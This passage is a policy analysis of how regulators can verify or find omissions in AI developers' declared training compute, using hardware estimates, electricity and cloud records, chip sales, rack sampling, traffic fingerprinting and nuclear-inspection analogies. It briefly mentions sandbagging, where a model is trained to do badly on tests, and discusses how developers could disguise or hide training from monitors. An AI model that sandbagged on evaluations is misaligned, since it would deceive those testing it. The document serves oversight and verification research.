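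For a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B, a factor of 2 doesn't change which EU rules apply, since even half of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP is well above the 10^25 threshold. For a model close to the threshold, it can. Suppose the developer of the invented mixture-of-experts model declares 9 × 10^24 FLOP and does not notify the Commission. A reviewer learns that the model trained on 10,000 accelerators of 10^15 FLOP/s for 49 days, assumes 40% utilisation and gets 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The two estimates differ by a factor of 1.9, which is normal, but only the reviewer's is above the EU threshold.

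Utilisation could explain the entire gap. At 21%, which is low but within the usual range, the same machines would have performed 9 × 10^24 operations and the declaration would be right. The reviewer can't tell from the two totals whether utilisation was 21% or 40%. The utilisation that the developer measured during the run would help, along with an account of how the developer measured it.

Erben and colleagues propose combining the two estimates into their harmonic mean, an average that is closer to the lower number. In the invented case it is about 1.2 × 10^25, so the model would count as above the threshold. With estimates of 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25, the harmonic mean is 8 × 10^24, and the model would count as below the threshold even though one estimate is double it. The authority gets a single number to apply, but the average doesn't show which estimate is more accurate.

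### The Commission's 30% margin

The Commission's guidelines let providers use any method, provided that the result is, in their best judgement, accurate within an overall error margin of 30% of the reported figure. Providers must document their method, assumptions and uncertainties, but they need not give two estimates. An authority that receives only a parameter-based figure therefore has to make the hardware estimate itself or ask for it.

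A declared 9 × 10^24 FLOP with a 30% margin covers 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25, so the true figure could be above the 10^25 threshold. With the same margin, this is true of any declared figure between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25.

Honest estimates can differ by a factor of 2, which is more than the 30% margin allows. The reviewer's estimate of 1.7 × 10^25 is 89% above the declared figure, far outside that margin. However, the words "best judgement" make this partly a test of good faith. If utilisation was actually 40%, the reviewer still has to ask whether the developer had reason to expect 21% when it made the estimate, and the documented assumptions help answer that. The Commission explains the margin partly by the difficulty of estimating before training ends. A developer that has finished the run has measurements, so it has less excuse for a large error.

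It is unclear whether the Commission has revised these rules. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) are dated 18 July 2025. That month, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) described them as a draft that the Commission would formally adopt after translation. A year later, Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dated them 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another. The April date may be when the Commission formally adopted them, and the July date may be a slip for 2025. Mayer Brown mentions no change to the margin, so 30% remains the best available figure.

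The threshold could also change. An internal Commission note listed a review of it among the priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, however, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI* (2026) that the Commission had not committed to an update. A higher threshold would spare today's borderline models, but other models would then fall just below it.

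### Electricity

Declared machine time can be checked against electricity bills. The site operator and its electricity supplier hold the meter readings. Annex XI of the AI Act also requires developers to document the known or estimated energy consumption of their models.

At 1,250 watts each, the figure used earlier, 10,000 accelerators running for 49 days use about 14.7 million kilowatt-hours. If the computing equipment's meter shows roughly that amount, the declared number of machines and days is plausible. If it shows 30 million, there were more machines than declared, they ran for longer, or something else in the building drew the extra power.

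The conversion from energy to FLOP is much rougher. A meter for the whole site includes cooling and losses in the power supply, which the reviewer has to subtract. An accelerator that is waiting for data still draws power, so the reviewer cannot tell from the reading whether utilisation was 21% or 40%. The reading also doesn't show whether the chips ran in FP8 or FP16, which leaves a factor of two uncertain. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, expect a reasonable approximation to be possible but caution that coarse readings may reveal only large violations.

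A meter also can't show what the machines were working on. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that climate simulations, molecular dynamics and financial modelling can look much like AI training in the power data. He finds no published study of how often power-based detection raises false alarms, and argues that regulators need such error rates before they base decisions on it. For now, European authorities will probably have to work with whatever energy figures developers volunteer, because the Commission's internal note gave energy reporting a lower priority for 2026, according to LexisNexis.

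### Cloud companies' records

If the developer rented its machines, the cloud company has records that the developer did not write. According to Ansari, these records cover the type and number of accelerators, chip-hours used, network layout, power draw and network traffic. Cloud companies already collect them for billing, fraud detection and improving their service, and he thinks they could be used for oversight now.

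An authority can estimate the compute a customer used on rented accelerators in two ways. It can multiply the accelerators' peak speed by the hours rented and an assumed utilisation, or it can use data on activity inside the cluster, such as traffic between machines. Erben and colleagues consider the activity data more precise, but warn that both methods give only an upper bound on the size of a training run, because the customer may do other work on the same machines.

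In the invented case, invoices for 10,000 accelerators over 49 days would confirm about 11.8 million accelerator-hours. At full theoretical speed, the accelerators could perform 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP in that time. The invoices therefore rule out a larger run on those machines but are consistent with both 9 × 10^24 and 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Activity data might narrow the range if the cloud company kept them and the accelerators were not shared with other work, since current tools can't measure each program's utilisation separately on shared accelerators.

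Some records also help separate training from other uses. A customer who rents tens of thousands of accelerators on one fast network for weeks has probably trained a large model. For less obvious cases, researchers have built classifiers that sort workloads by their patterns of power, network traffic and memory use. Ansari reports that such classifiers identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. No one has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work, and accuracy falls when a developer spreads training across several providers.

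Even in favorable conditions, a classifier that is 95% accurate makes many errors. Suppose a developer truthfully declares that it used 20 of its 1,000 rented blocks of machine time for training and the other 980 for other work. If the classifier is wrong 5% of the time on each kind, it will flag 49 of the 980 as training and miss one of the 20. The authority would then have 49 false flags and 19 correct ones, so a flag can justify questioning the developer but not finding that the declaration is false.

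Each cloud company sees only the work on its own machines, so if a developer used three of them, none could confirm its total. Around 75% of data centres are outside Europe, according to Erben and colleagues, so the AI Office would often need another government's cooperation to compel disclosure. The researchers suggest a voluntary alternative in which developers ask their cloud companies for records and submit them as proof. This would suit a developer whose declaration is accurate, and a refusal to ask would be weak evidence that a declaration is inaccurate.

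### Chip sales

Manufacturers and distributors know how many accelerators they sold, and customs offices know how many they recorded crossing a border. A reviewer can compare deliveries to an address with the number its owner declared, as with the earlier invoice for 35,000 machines. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring sellers to disclose large transactions. Wasil and colleagues propose checking customs data for imports far beyond what a region's declared facilities need.

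Chip sales records are a weak test of the compute declared for a single training run. Meta announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s, and Llama 3.1 405B used fewer than 5% of that number. All 350,000 chips, running for 90 days at 40% utilisation, could perform about 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, nearly 30 times what the model required. Even a perfectly accurate sales record would therefore have been consistent with almost any figure Meta might have declared.

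Sales records also don't show what the buyer did with the machines afterwards. The US State Department tries to close this gap for defence exports through its Blue Lantern programme, which checks transactions before licensing, before shipment and after delivery. Wasil and colleagues see it as a model for AI hardware. However, checks after delivery require people on site, so the authority is no longer relying on sales data at that stage.

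### What performance can reveal

An authority can test how well a model performs with access to the model alone, without anyone's records. Research from 2020 found that a language model's error in predicting unseen text falls smoothly as developers add parameters, data and compute. Erben and colleagues suggest that a reviewer could use this relationship to estimate, from a model's test results, the compute that such performance normally takes, and then compare the estimate with the declaration. They think the method might work for spot checks on models declared well below the threshold, but they describe it as possible in theory and give no margin of error.

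Their own 2025 study gives good reasons for caution. The link between performance and the compute of the main training run has weakened, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same level with less compute and because much of the improvement now comes from later training. For example, the developers of Tülu 405B, a version of Llama 3.1 405B, trained it further on comparisons between better and worse answers. This took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly one 80,000th of the compute used to train the original model. The study reports average scores of 58.2 without this kind of training and 61.2 with it. The gain is modest, but a reviewer who used the old relationship to convert those three points into compute would greatly overestimate how much the developers used.

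A model that performs surprisingly well for its declared compute may have an innocent explanation. A small model that learns from the answers of a large one can perform much better than expected from its own training compute. The Commission's counting rules widen this gap by letting the provider leave out the compute used to train the large model. Some models also improve when they use more computing on each answer, which is not part of training.

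Poor performance is no clearer as evidence, because scores depend on how the tester words the questions, and a developer can train a model to do badly on a test, a practice known as sandbagging. This check is the easiest for an authority to carry out alone, but its results are the hardest to turn into a number. It is better suited to choosing which declarations to examine than to deciding whether one is false.

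### Counting machines on site

An inspector can test a facility's declared equipment directly by opening racks, the cabinets that hold the servers, and comparing their contents with the list. A large site has too many racks to open them all without disrupting work, so the inspector draws some at random. If a share p of the racks differs from the declaration and the inspector opens n of them, the chance of finding at least one is:

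1 − (1 − p)^n

If 5% of racks don't match the list, an inspector who checks 59 randomly chosen racks has about a 95% chance of finding at least one mismatch. The chance that all 59 match is 0.95^59, or about 4.9%.

| Share of racks misdeclared | Chance that 59 random racks include at least one | Racks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 2% | 70% | 149 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 10% | 99.8% | 29 |

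The number of racks that need checking barely depends on the size of the site. Checking 56 is enough in a facility where 25 of 500 racks are wrong, and 59 is enough in one with 50,000 racks and the same share wrong.

The calculation assumes that the inspector draws from a complete list of racks, that every rack is equally likely to be chosen, and that nobody can change a rack's contents between the draw and the visit. It also assumes that the inspector always recognises a wrong rack. If the inspector notices only half of them, the number of racks to open rises from 59 to 119. If the owner picks convenient racks instead, the calculation doesn't apply, however many the inspector opens.

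A clean result means that if 5% or more of the racks had not matched the declaration, the inspector would very probably have found one. It doesn't mean the declaration has a 95% chance of being accurate, and it doesn't cover a second hall that was never on the list.

The count is also more precise than the rest of the compute estimate. If 5% of the racks held twice as many accelerators as declared, the facility's capacity would be only 5% higher than the filing implied, whereas utilisation in the invented case was uncertain by a factor of 1.9. Inspection can therefore remove almost all doubt about the number of machines but leave most of the doubt about training compute. Inspectors also see the site only as it is on the day of the visit, which may be months after the run. Wasil and colleagues think that inspectors who want to detect particular training runs will probably need chips that log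 their own activity.

### When everything agrees

If all the figures a developer submits are consistent with each other, that is good evidence against mistakes. An engineer who miscounts the training tokens has no reason to make a matching error in the accelerator-hours, so the two figures will be inconsistent and someone will notice.

Agreement between the two estimates is much weaker evidence against fabrication. The estimates use different inputs, but the developer supplies all of them (active parameters, tokens, machines, days and utilisation), so a developer who invents a total can also invent inputs that produce it by both formulas. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing estimates would not detect fraudulent reporting. They think direct verification would require the authority or a trusted third party to have access to the hardware.

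Outside records make fabrication harder, because the electricity supplier, the cloud company and the chip seller would all need records that match the false declaration. How much harder depends on whether those companies are independent of the developer and how exact their records are. In the invented case, the bill, the invoices and the inspector's count could all be genuine and agree on 10,000 accelerators for 49 days, but the true total could still be 9 × 10^24 or 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Which total is right depends on utilisation, which only the developer measures in its own data centre.

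Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, and that none has an independent technical means of verifying them. The most direct remedy would be an accelerator that keeps a count of its own operations that its owner cannot alter. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and power, but its designers meant them for finding faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against an owner who wants to deceive. An alternative design, which has no working prototype, would put a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure to monitor everything that enters and leaves the chip. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the world's accelerators to contain them.

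## How can an authority find what was left out?

An omission leaves the reviewer no declared figure to test. If a developer reports model A correctly and leaves out model B, the reviewer can check A's tokens, machines and electricity, find everything in order, and still know nothing about B. Even a tamper-proof counter on an accelerator would not reveal a second data hall that the owner had never mentioned.

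An authority can show that a filing is incomplete by finding one undeclared model, but no search can show with certainty that a filing is complete, because the developer might have trained another model somewhere the authority didn't look. In practice, the authority has to ask how large an omission its checks could have missed.

An authority can't search directly for a model it has never heard of, but it can look for the machines used to train one, because training a large model takes thousands of accelerators for weeks or months. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that computing power is the best resource to account for, because electricity has too many other uses and data and algorithms take up too little space. Their working paper, written mostly at the research institute RAND, is about treaties between states, but much of its reasoning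 also applies to a regulator overseeing a company.

A developer may leave out some of the work done at a facility the authority knows about, or it may leave out the whole facility. The methods for finding these two kinds of omission have little in common, and being good at one doesn't make up for being bad at the other. Suppose an authority has a 90% chance of noticing an undeclared training run at a known facility and a 20% chance of finding an undeclared facility. A developer that wanted to hide a model would train it at an undeclared facility, so the authority's chance of finding the model would be about 20%.

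An unlisted data centre matters to the authority because a developer may have trained a model there that it had to report. The missing listing does not in itself break any current AI law, since none requires a facility declaration.

### Adding up the accelerator-hours

For a known facility, the main method is compute accounting. The authority works out how many accelerator-hours were available, subtracts the hours that the declared jobs used, and asks whether the remainder is large enough to hide anything important. Here is an invented ledger for the hypothetical facility with 20,000 accelerators:

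| Entry for 90 days | Accelerator-hours |
|---|---|
| Available | 43.2 million |
| Training model A (4 × 10^25 FLOP) | 27.8 million |
| Experiments and fine-tuning | 3.5 million |
| Answering users' questions | 6.0 million |
| Repairs and idle time | 2.2 million |
| Unexplained | 3.7 million |

An authority can rule out a large undeclared training run without accounting for every accelerator-hour. At 10^15 FLOP/s per accelerator and 40% utilisation, the 3.7 million unexplained accelerator-hours come to about 5.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly half the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If those assumptions hold, nobody could have used the missing hours to train a model above the threshold from scratch.

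These assumptions may not hold. In FP8, the same hours could yield about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold. The developer might also have a second facility with an equal gap, and the two gaps together would exceed the threshold even in 16-bit arithmetic. To allow for combined gaps, Baker and colleagues suggest setting a stricter limit for each check, such as half the amount that matters overall.

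The ledger also depends on the utilisation the authority assumes for the declared jobs. Model A's 27.8 million hours are based on 40% utilisation. If the authority believes a competent developer would have reached 50%, it will accept only 22.2 million hours for this run and count the other 5.6 million as unexplained. That raises the unexplained total to 9.3 million hours, enough for a hidden run of about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP at 50% utilisation, even though the developer may have hidden nothing and just had slow software.

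Baker and colleagues recommend that the authority assume high efficiency, because otherwise a developer could run a declared job faster than expected and use the saved hours for something else. To limit false alarms, they would base the assumption on what similar clusters achieve in practice. They would also offer technical help to developers who fall short of that level.

The authority can also count operations instead of hours. Sensors record each accelerator's power use, and the authority uses these records to estimate how many operations the machines performed. It has to allow for recomputation. If model A's developer repeated every forward pass, the machines performed about 5.3 × 10^25 operations, against a declared total of 4 × 10^25. An authority that made no allowance for this would wrongly conclude that 1.3 × 10^25 operations were missing from an accurate ledger.

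The authority could also compare each job's power use and data traffic over time with what it would expect from the declared work. This is a more detailed version of the cloud companies' workload classifiers and is just as untested against deliberate disguise.

Putting one sensor on each accelerator would give the smallest errors, but it would take millions of devices across the industry. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less precise. Because all these methods have some error, they could miss a small undeclared job, although a run using a quarter of a facility should be much harder to miss.

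### Testing the entries in the ledger

A ledger can balance even if someone made up a job to fill a gap, so the authority has to confirm that at least some of the listed work took place.

During training, the developer would regularly save copies of the model's weights and record the data used between copies. The authority would then choose only a few of these intervals to check, at random so that the developer couldn't predict which ones. For each, it would start from the saved weights, repeat the training on the recorded data and check whether the result roughly matches the next saved copy. Ansari traces this idea to proof-of-learning, a technique that other researchers later adapted for regulation.

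The match is only approximate, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different machines. That tolerance could let fabricated records pass, and Baker and colleagues consider reliable tests for fabrication an open research problem. The check also requires computers that both sides trust, since developers will not put their weights and data on an outsider's ordinary servers.

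Work unrelated to AI needs its own tests. Repeating a model's training cannot verify a customer's claim to have simulated the weather. A reviewer can at least ask whether the claim makes sense for the company. Baker and colleagues give the example of a major AI developer that reports using $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations.

An authority can check the declared number of accelerators by opening randomly chosen racks, but only in the rooms its inspectors know about. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, inspects some facilities during construction to make sure they have no hidden rooms or pipes. An AI authority could do the same for large data centres by comparing the building with its plans before the servers arrive.

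### Fingerprinting a cluster's traffic

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose monitoring a cluster's cables instead of its machines, which are the focus of compute accounting. They aim to make it impractical to get the results of undeclared work out of the cluster without leaving evidence.

The proposal relies on hashes. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short string of fixed length. The same data always produces the same string, a change of one letter produces a completely different one, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the data. A hash therefore serves as a fingerprint: an authority that holds it can later recognise the original data without having seen it before. The process has six steps:

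1. The operator routes every cable between the cluster and the outside world through a gateway device.
2. The gateway overwrites the parts of each message's technical label that the operator could otherwise choose freely, and sends messages on at fixed times. Where it needs random numbers, the operator and the authority generate them jointly so that neither can control them.
3. The gateway sorts the contents of the messages into batches, computes a hash of each batch and sends only the hashes to the authority. The operator keeps the contents.
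4. Optical splitters give both sides a copy of the signals. The operator can confirm that only hashes reach the authority, and the authority can confirm that nobody has altered them.
5. Later, the authority picks some hashes at random. For each one, the operator finds the prompts and answers that made up the batch and sends them to a secure facility.
6. The facility runs the declared model on the same prompts, rebuilds the batch and computes its hash. If the two hashes match, the operator's record of that batch is genuine.

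The paper illustrates the record-keeping with batches of 150 network packets. Suppose one answer takes 120 packets and the next takes 70. The first batch contains the whole first answer and the first 30 packets of the second, so to rebuild a batch, the operator must know exactly where it ends.

The authority can challenge a random sample of batches, using the same formula as for random checks of racks. If the operator misreported 0.1% of the batches, 3,200 random challenges would have a 96% chance of including at least one of them. The number of challenges needed for that chance stays the same however much traffic passes through the gateway.

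For a cluster of 100,000 accelerators answering users at full speed, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the operator would have to store up to 1,260 petabytes of contents a year (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). The authority would hold up to 200 petabytes of hashes. The operator's hard drives would cost an estimated €22.5 million, less than 1% of what the cluster would cost. The estimate assumes extremely wasteful storage, and larger batches and compression could reduce it many times over.

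Nobody has built the device. The paper reports a software simulation that handled about 39 megabits per second, but the 100,000-accelerator cluster would send out about 40 gigabytes (320 gigabits) per second, roughly 8,000 times as much. Engineers have already built traffic filters that run at 100 gigabits per second, and stock exchanges use comparable equipment to record trades, which makes the gap less discouraging. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

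The design depends on several assumptions. The gateway must be the only way for information to leave the building, which requires physical monitoring. The operator must keep complete records for as long as the authority may ask for them. The secure facility must be able to reproduce a model's answers exactly, which is often difficult because tiny rounding differences can change a word. The authority therefore has to tolerate some variation, in which an operator could in principle hide information. Cankaya and colleagues regard this as by far the largest remaining weakness, although newer software can make a model's answers exactly repeatable.

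Fingerprinting doesn't directly detect an undeclared training run either. The run could take place entirely inside the cluster, and the authority would notice only if the run's results left in traffic that didn't match the declared work. The proposal therefore complements a ledger of accelerator-hours but can't replace it. It also focuses on clusters that answer users' questions and doesn't cover undeclared facilities.

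### Which methods are ready

Ansari rates 20 ways of using hardware to govern AI. The ratings below cover those that could help to find omissions.

| Method | Readiness | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Usable now | Takes many people and is not continuous |
| Power metering | Usable now for coarse checks | Does not identify AI work |
| Analysis of trade data | Usable now | Shows movements of chips, not their use |
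| Customer identification | Needs some development | Customers can divide work among cloud companies |
| Chip registry | Needs some development | Requires a reliable identity for every chip |
| Location checks by software | Needs some development | Large-scale deception remains a theoretical concern |
| Tamper-resistant operation counters | Needs research | No working prototype |
| Proof of training from saved weights | Needs research | No protocol that is both efficient and provably secure |
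| Secure areas inside accelerators | Needs research | Do not yet cover large clusters |

To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a coded question and times the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 2 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most about 600 kilometres in total, and the chip is within about 300 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The method could show that a chip is no longer in the country where its owner declared it, but it could not distinguish between two buildings in the same city.

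Secure areas inside accelerators, known as trusted execution environments, isolate a program from the machine's owner and can issue a signed statement of what ran. The H100 already has them, but they have a poor record against attackers. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of such features. Hardware flaws often cannot be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

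Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) similarly finds that the vast majority of the approaches it examines need years of research before they can be used. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues also judge that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could after five years of serious effort.

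All of them assume a hostile government that might control its own chip makers and silence its own staff. A national regulator dealing with a company is in a stronger position, since it may be able to demand records from suppliers or send inspectors. Scher and Thiergart note that physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. The bigger obstacle for a domestic authority may be that none of the current laws requires a ledger of accelerator-hours.

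### Looking for customers and chips

A ledger doesn't help with a facility the authority doesn't know about. If the developer rents the machines, the cloud company still knows that it has a large customer. Customer identification, which banks call "know your customer", would require the cloud company to find out who that customer is, who ultimately owns it and what it wants the computing for. The revoked Executive Order 14110 imposed a version of this on American cloud companies with foreign customers.

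Ansari describes a proposal in which cloud companies keep a running total of each customer's accelerator-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold. They would not need to see the customer's code or data. At 40% utilisation, reaching a threshold of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million accelerator-hours, so a warning at a quarter of the threshold would come after about 17 million. If a customer used 20 million hours at each of four companies, all four would issue a warning, but only an authority that matched the warnings to the same customer could see that the total was 80 million.

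This method has no minimum size, since an authority could set the warning level as low as it liked. But it would miss developers that train on their own machines, because they aren't any provider's customers.

Chip sales cover those machines too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with proposals for carrying it out, would have governments collect several years of sales records. These would come from chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. An authority could then draw up a ledger for a whole country, as in this invented case:

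| Accelerators | Number |
|---|---|
| Sold into the country | 60,000 |
| Declared at known facilities | 47,000 |
| Re-exported, according to customs records | 4,000 |
| Scrapped or kept as spares | 3,000 |
| Unexplained | 6,000 |

If the 6,000 missing accelerators were in one cluster, they could train a model past the EU threshold in 48 days at 40% utilisation. They could just as well be spread across dozens of universities and small companies. Sales records show that the chips exist but not where they are or whether they are used together, so the authority would have to follow up with the buyers.

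Scher and Thiergart think that tracking chips is more reliable than looking for hidden data centres. Only a few companies make advanced chips, so there are few sources to trace them from, wherever they end up. Developers are also getting better at distributed training, in which one model is trained across several distant sites. According to Ansari, start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters this way over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small compared with Llama 3.1 405B, but as the technique improves, an undeclared "facility" may be spread across many ordinary rooms.

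Baker and colleagues propose a chain of custody for new chips, from factory to destruction, with inspectors checking the location and owner of a random sample. Chips already sold are harder to trace because nobody recorded where they all went. Trade statistics can help by showing unusual flows through intermediary countries. Wasil and colleagues also propose looking for large purchases of AI hardware in bank reports of suspicious transactions, which investigators already use against money laundering.

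### Looking for buildings

Large data centres are hard to hide from above. They need cooling equipment, power lines and substations, and they give off heat that infrared cameras can detect. The draft treaty paper notes that a site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city.

The best public map covers a minority of the world's AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how to verify and enforce AI treaties, reports that the research organisation Epoch AI has used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate facilities that house 15% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. An authority that relied on this map would have no location for the other 85%, about 17 million chips. Those chips are not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI concentrated on sites large and visible enough to confirm from public sources.

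*How to Catch a GPU* concludes that sites with computing power equal to 10,000 H100s are "still mostly detectable", mainly by satellite, but that detection becomes intractable as sites get smaller. Cooling equipment distinguishes a data centre from other large buildings, and a smaller site needs less of it. Power data don't reveal small sites either, because their demand doesn't stand out from that of other businesses.

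The next table shows what sites of different sizes can do, assuming 16-bit arithmetic, 40% utilisation and 1,250 watts per accelerator.

| H100s at one site | Power | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.25 MW | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| 5,000 | 6.25 MW | 58 days | 579 days |
| 10,000 | 12.5 MW | 29 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 125 MW | 2.9 days | 29 days |

Satellite images are a reasonable safeguard against a single undeclared site training a model at the 10^26 threshold in the American state laws, because a site too small to spot reliably would need most of a year or longer to do so. They are a much weaker safeguard at the EU's threshold, which a site with 5,000 H100s, half the size that the study considers mostly detectable, would reach in two months.

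A satellite image can help an authority find a data centre, but it doesn't show the owner, the type of chip or the work being done there. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and most of the equipment inside them may have nothing to do with AI. The authority can look up the building's address in its register. If the address is missing, it has a reason to send someone.

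### Three weapons declarations

Nuclear and chemical inspectors have spent decades looking for omissions in states' self-declarations. They tried to check whether the first declarations from North Korea, South Africa and Syria were complete.

North Korea gave the IAEA its initial declaration in May 1992, and inspectors arrived the same month. The declaration listed seven sites and about 90 grams of plutonium, which North Korea said it had separated from damaged fuel in a single operation in 1990. The inspectors took samples and had laboratories measure how long ago the plutonium had been separated.

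The measurement works because one form of plutonium decays into another element, americium, with a half-life of about 14 years. About 5% of it decays in the first year and about 14% within three years. Chemical separation removes the americium, which then starts to build up again, so the proportion of americium shows how long ago the separation took place. Within months, the inspectors had physical evidence that North Korea's declaration was wrong. The samples indicated separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991, not just one in 1990, and the plutonium did not match the waste that North Korea presented.

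The samples proved the omission in less than a year, but the IAEA did not learn how much plutonium was missing. American satellite images pointed to two undeclared sites that appeared to hold waste, and in February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to them. North Korea refused and announced in March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's governing board found it in non-compliance in April. More than three decades later, the agency has still not been able to establish the full history of the country's plutonium, and nobody outside North Korea knows for certain how much was left out.

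South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and declared its stock of nuclear material that autumn. It did not mention the nuclear weapons it had built, because it had dismantled them before joining and the declaration covered only the material that remained. In March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk announced that the country had made six bombs.

The IAEA had to establish whether the declared stock included all the highly enriched uranium that South Africa had ever produced. The government opened its old operating records to inspectors, who used them to reconstruct years of production at the enrichment plant. They compared the amount of uranium-235 that went into the plant with the amount that came out in products and waste. At first the two amounts didn't match. After further work, the agency concluded in September 1993, about two years after the declaration, that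 the declared stock was consistent with what the plant could have produced.

A finding of "consistent" still allowed for measurement error. Suppose 700 kilograms of uranium-235 went into a hypothetical plant and inspectors find 500 kilograms in the waste, so about 200 kilograms should be in the products. A 5% error in the waste measurement would change that result by 25 kilograms, which the IAEA treats as enough for one bomb. A historical balance can therefore make a large omission implausible, but it can't rule out a small one. The IAEA's confidence depended partly on South Africa's cooperation, including access to sites and former staff.

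Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons material. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversaw the removal of this stock from Syria by June 2014. Checking whether the declaration was complete proved harder. The OPCW set up a team to do this in 2014, and the team's samples contained traces of chemicals that did not match what Syria had reported. Syria amended its declaration more than a dozen times, often after inspectors had raised a problem.

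When the Assad government fell in December 2024, eleven years after Syria's first declaration, most of the roughly two dozen issues the team had raised were still unresolved. The new government invited the inspectors back, and in 2025 the OPCW said more than 100 sites might have played a part in the programme. Syria had originally declared about two dozen.

### How far the comparison holds

North Korea's omission came to light because plutonium carries physical evidence of its history. AI chips, by contrast, are the same afterwards whether they trained an undeclared model, served a chatbot or stood idle, so an inspector who arrives a year later can count them but can't take a sample that dates their last training run. Electricity bills, network logs and saved weights may survive, but the developer keeps the logs and weights and could alter or delete them.

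South Africa is the closer parallel. Inspectors there relied mainly on a balance of inputs and outputs, which is also how a ledger of accelerator-hours works. They could draw up the balance because the plant had kept detailed records for years. An AI authority that wants to do the same must require operators to keep such records in advance. Traffic fingerprinting would also create a trace that the chips don't leave by themselves. If an operator later changed the stored contents of a batch, their hash would no longer match the one the authority already held. But fingerprinting cannot cover anything the cluster did before the gateway was installed.

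Nuclear inspectors also have the advantage that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb hardly changes, so a balance that was precise enough in 1993 would still be precise enough today. But the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability keeps falling. An unaccounted-for 5 × 10^24 FLOP may be too little to matter one year and enough to train a dangerous model a few years later, even if the legal threshold has not moved.

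An AI authority's task is in some respects easier than a weapons inspector's. Only a few manufacturers make accelerators, and most of the companies that buy them operate openly, with suppliers, landlords and employees who can contradict their filings. Outside information also mattered in the weapons cases. American intelligence supplied the images of North Korea's suspected waste sites, and according to Baker and colleagues, the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than discovering them itself.

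Nuclear inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. North Korea's refusal in 1993 did not reveal how much plutonium it had, but it was enough for a finding of non-compliance. A similar rule for AI would help where measurements cannot fill the gaps. A developer with 3.7 million unexplained accelerator-hours would have to account for them, and the authority would not have to prove what they were used for.

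## When is an accurate declaration misleading?

Ledgers, electricity meters and rack counts help an authority find wrong or missing figures. They are less useful when every figure in a filing is correct but the filing still gives the reader a false belief.

Suppose, in an invented case, that an authority asks a developer two questions. Has its model M passed 10^26 operations, counted the way California counts them? And what have outside tests of M found? The developer replies with four sentences:

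1. Our northern campus holds 20,000 accelerators.
2. Over the calendar year, the campus ran at 13% of its theoretical capacity.
3. Pre-training of M at the campus used 8.3 × 10^25 FLOP.
4. An outside laboratory tested M for help with biological weapons and found no dangerous capability.

Pre-training is the long first stage of training, before fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. All four sentences are true, but a reader would probably draw three false conclusions from them: that M is below 10^26 operations, that the campus is idle most of the time, and that the released model has passed an outside test.

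Checking the arithmetic only makes the reply more convincing, because multiplying 20,000 accelerators by 10^15 FLOP/s, the seconds in a year and 13% gives 8.2 × 10^25 FLOP, almost exactly the figure in the third sentence.

### Four ways to mislead with a true sentence

| Sentence | Source of the false impression | What the developer left out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Boundary | A second site, joined to the campus by private fibre, has 3,600 more accelerators. They did part of the same pre-training run and added 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. |
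| 2 | Period | The campus opened on 3 September and ran at 40% from then until the end of the year. |
| 3 | Definition | "Pre-training" excludes the reinforcement learning that followed in January, which took another 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. |
| 4 | Missing qualification | The laboratory tested a version saved before the reinforcement learning. No outsider has tested the released version. |

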